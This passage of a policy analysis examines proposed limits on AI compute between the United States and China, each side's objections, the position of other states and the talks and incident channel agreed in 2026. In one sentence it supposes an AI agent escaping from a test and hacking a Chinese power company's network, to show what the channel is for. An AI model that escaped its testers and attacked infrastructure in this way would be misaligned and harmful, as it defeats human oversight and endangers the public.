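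Reassurance can also backfire. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an 80 per cent chance that the United States will gain it and a 60 per cent chance that it will misuse it, for a total danger of 24 per cent. New American rules on AI-designed weapons might lower the rival's estimate of the chance of misuse to 50 per cent but also lead it to think that such weapons are coming. If it then put the chance that a decisive advantage is possible at 70 per cent, the total would rise to 28 per cent and the rival would attack. Patell and Guest recognise this risk but expect the benefits to outweigh it, because new rules would be only weak evidence of a decisive weapon.

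Mueller advises a leading state with a nervous rival not to exaggerate what AI can do for its armed forces. He notes that foreign audiences pay most attention to words and actions that confirm their suspicions. The current US National Security Strategy, as quoted in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026), says that AI "will decide the future of military power". American companies also have a financial reason to make big claims about their technology, and the government has little control over what they say.

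## What do states object to, and what have they agreed?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but none of their published agreements limits compute. Critics in each country expect a limit to favour the other. Which country a limit would favour depends mostly on the type of limit. Other states have their own reasons to object to a deal between the two leading countries.

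### American objections

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the fullest American case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by a think tank that is sceptical of arms control in general. They think China wants limits on AI because it is behind in leading models and hardware, so it gains if everyone else slows down, and because it intends to cheat. American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, they argue, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. They would prefer the United States to deny China chips, manufacturing tools, cloud services and skilled people, and to develop its own AI as fast as possible.

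The Trump administration shares the worry about losing the lead. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, argued in November that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

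The fear that China would catch up is justified if only the United States slows down, since Chinese models are only months behind. An equal ceiling on total compute would also hurt the United States far more than China. But a freeze would preserve the American lead in chips, and Dodge and Hochberg do not consider that case separately.

Their two reasons also weaken each other. China would need chips to cheat, and it is behind in large part because it is short of them. Under a strict limit, however, even a small hidden stock of chips would matter.

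Dodge and Hochberg argue that China would cheat, citing German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. Soviet compliance depended a lot on inspection. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme in breach of a 1972 convention that had no inspectors, but it destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under the 1987 missile treaty, which did have them. In 2014, thirteen years after those inspections ended, the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty. Better inspections would not have helped with the German violations, because other governments knew about them and lacked the will to respond.

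Dodge and Hochberg are right that an agreement without inspections would constrain the United States more than China, because a Chinese company would have little fear of punishment at home if its government had ordered it to break the rules.

They also argue that nobody can count and cap AI like weapons. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with no change that an inspector could see. In their view, states compete over computing time, model parameters, engineers and electricity, and inspectors could not put a ceiling on any of these. (According to a note at the end of the article, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part that contains this argument.)

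This is true of parameters and engineers, but inspectors can count chips whatever their owners use them for. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy relies on tracking chips, including those already sold, and they concede that current enforcement is leaky. An embargo can work despite more leaks than a treaty can, since it only has to make chips scarce. Even so, if governments learned to enforce an embargo as strictly as Dodge and Hochberg want, they would have solved much of the problem of verifying a limit.

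Some American analysts support talks but want to keep compute out of them. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices on shared dangers such as cyberattacks and unreliable models. It would keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the talks. This would make early progress easier but exclude most of what each side could offer in return for a limit on compute.

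### Chinese objections

Chinese critics fear that the United States would use an agreement to make its lead permanent. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times (2026), argued before the September summit that Washington wanted global rules that would keep other countries at a permanent disadvantage. Chen expected the talks to produce a few weak clauses on risk and no American concessions on technology or export controls. A *Global Times* commentary in July similarly argued that Washington no longer hoped to eliminate China as a competitor and was trying to keep its advantage for as long as possible.

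Chen holds no office, but the prediction has been accurate so far. Neither the September nor the November summit eased export controls. Chen also expected America's containment policy to become more obvious after the midterm elections in early November. The Commerce Department announced its restrictions on renting compute about two weeks after the vote, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

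Chinese officials put the objection in terms of sovereignty. The two governments say they want a relationship based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said respect includes accepting each country's choice of social system and development path, and its core interests (Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)). A limit enforced by American chips would be hard to reconcile with that kind of respect. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed making exported chips report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied there were any.

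China's purchases also suggest that it does not want to depend on American hardware. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they may now buy, because China was trying to develop its own.

A freeze would look especially unfair to China. The United States would have about 30 times as much compute per person because its population is so much smaller. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, told a World Economic Forum panel in June that China's greatest advantage was its many factories and uses for AI, and had never been building the largest model. A cap on training runs would hardly affect that strategy, but a low ceiling on total compute would limit how many factories could use AI. China might therefore accept a cap on training more readily than a freeze.

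The American complaint applies mostly to an equal ceiling, and the Chinese one to a freeze. Negotiators could seek a compromise, such as a ratio of American to Chinese computing power that starts near seven to one and narrows over several years. Critics on both sides would still object, but neither country would have to accept the outcome it fears most.

### Other states

A limit that covered only chips in the United States and China would leave out about 18 per cent of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, which is nearly twice as much as China has. American companies own some of that compute, and an agreement could include their share by counting chips by owner rather than by location.

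If the two leading countries froze their stocks of computing power while all other countries together kept increasing theirs 2.5-fold a year, the others would match the American stock in about eighteen months. They could do it in less than six months if they also bought every new chip that the two leading countries would have bought, provided they could build and power the data centres. A lasting freeze would therefore have to limit what chip factories produce and whom they supply.

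This gives a lot of influence to the few smaller states whose companies supply the chip industry, such as the Netherlands and South Korea. The Cairo Review essay describes how American export controls drew Japan and the Netherlands into the dispute with China against their will, and both continued to resist parts of the rules. Supplier states could reasonably ask for a say in any agreement that restricted their companies' sales.

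Taiwan would be harder to include, although its factories make most of the leading chips and inspectors would need access to them. Beijing claims the island and would object to a treaty that treated Taiwan's government as a party. That government would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors, and it might also worry that Taiwan's status would become part of the bargain. At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026).

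A country outside the agreement could make money by hosting forbidden training runs for companies that wanted to escape the limit. It could also let one of the two leading states use a foreign company to do what that state had promised not to do at home. Host countries can police such evasion if they want to. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misstating the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. But a government that had no part in writing the limit would have less reason to enforce it.

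Other states could also be shut out of information and technology. The Cairo Review essay warns that as American laboratories become more secretive, other governments, including American allies, will find it harder to judge how close the leaders are to artificial general intelligence. If Washington and Beijing inspected each other and kept the results to themselves, allies would know even less by comparison. Many countries now download Chinese open-weight models, and a deal that restricted the release of these models would take away the best AI some of those countries can run for themselves.

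Nuclear history suggests that a few determined states would refuse to join an agreement to limit AI computing power. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. China denounced the treaty as a fraud designed to protect the existing powers, and tested its first bomb the following year. Most countries eventually joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, partly because it promised states without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology and committed the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. But India rejected the treaty as discriminatory and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

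A similar offer for AI might include access to leading models for states that accept limits. Dodge and Hochberg see a danger in this, because technology and trained people from Atoms for Peace, the American programme to share civilian nuclear technology, sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. The danger would be smaller if states could use a model on secure hardware without receiving the model itself. But they would then depend on whoever controlled the hardware, and China objects to this kind of dependence.

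Middle powers have so far done more to promote testing than limits. Britain launched the Bletchley process in 2023 to bring governments, including China's, together on the safety of advanced models. Within about eighteen months, it had helped create a network of AI safety institutes that work with leading developers on testing. The testing helps governments outside the two leading countries learn what the models can do, but it doesn't restrict anyone's chips.

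China is offering such states a different forum. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and in July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South. Dodge and Hochberg regard the proposed organisation as a way for Beijing to write the rules and slow down the leading country. That may be part of the motive, but a country with few chips and no leading developer could still prefer the organisation to a pact that the two leading countries wrote by themselves.

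### What the United States and China have agreed

The agreements between the two governments deal mainly with communication. Two of them also contain promises about military conduct.

| Meeting | What the leaders agreed | What it does for stability |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2023 | To start government talks on AI | Communication |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | A promise with no means of checking it |
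| Beijing, May 2026 | To start a new government dialogue on AI | Communication |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents | Communication, and perhaps some transparency about testing |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should be involved in major military decisions, by Bessent's account | A promise with no means of checking it |

Officials held the first round of talks in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the meeting stalled and recommend that both governments send technical experts along with senior officials.

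In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States gave up nothing, since it had adopted the same policy on its own in 2022. Neither government can inspect the other's command system to check that it is keeping the promise. The promise still addresses a real danger, because a state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack has a reason to automate its retaliation.

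The September 2026 summit produced the most detailed commitments. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with another session due in November. The two militaries also agreed to conclude, as soon as possible, a memorandum on preventing crises. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House published almost the same text on AI but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

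The first item on Xinhua's list is an agreement to build a relationship of "strategic stability". The rest of the list includes tariffs, drugs and two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo, but does not mention first strikes or military build-ups. Both governments evidently use the phrase much more broadly than Cold War strategists did.

The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. For instance, if an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's network, Washington could explain that it had not ordered an attack. Beijing might not believe this, but would have a reason to investigate before retaliating.

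The governments have not publicly settled the details that would make the channel reliable. It is unclear which incidents would require a warning (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also have not announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

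A state can also refuse to use a channel that exists. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, is more hopeful about the present effort. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang interprets the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

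It is unclear whether the dialogue's November session took place. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which would bring a little transparency. The session was still due a week later, and published accounts of the Shenzhen summit on 19 November do not mention it. Even a regular dialogue could struggle, because neither government has an institution with both the ability to test models and authority over national security, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026).

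The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is even vaguer. Bessent first described it as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then as a rule that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The second version would allow an AI system to order a small drone strike by itself. Xinhua's account of the meeting (edited by Xiong) includes neither version, only Xi's call to keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports in its headline that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

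A clear rule of this kind could make accidental escalation less likely by giving someone a chance to question a machine's advice. But a commander who approved every recommendation within seconds would technically comply, and an inspector could not easily distinguish this from careful review. The rule would also do little to ease the fear that a rival's AI lead will shift the balance of power, since a state can keep humans in charge of a rapidly growing arsenal.

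Trump also told NBC after the meeting that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" for superintelligence but had not discussed what the minimum was (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of the technology. Before the September summit, he had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Xi nevertheless urged safeguards at that summit, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

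Xi supports safeguards, but Xinhua's reports on the September and November meetings contain no proposal to cap chips, data centres or training runs. The only major restrictions on either country's compute are still those the United States imposes on China and those China places on its own imports. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.
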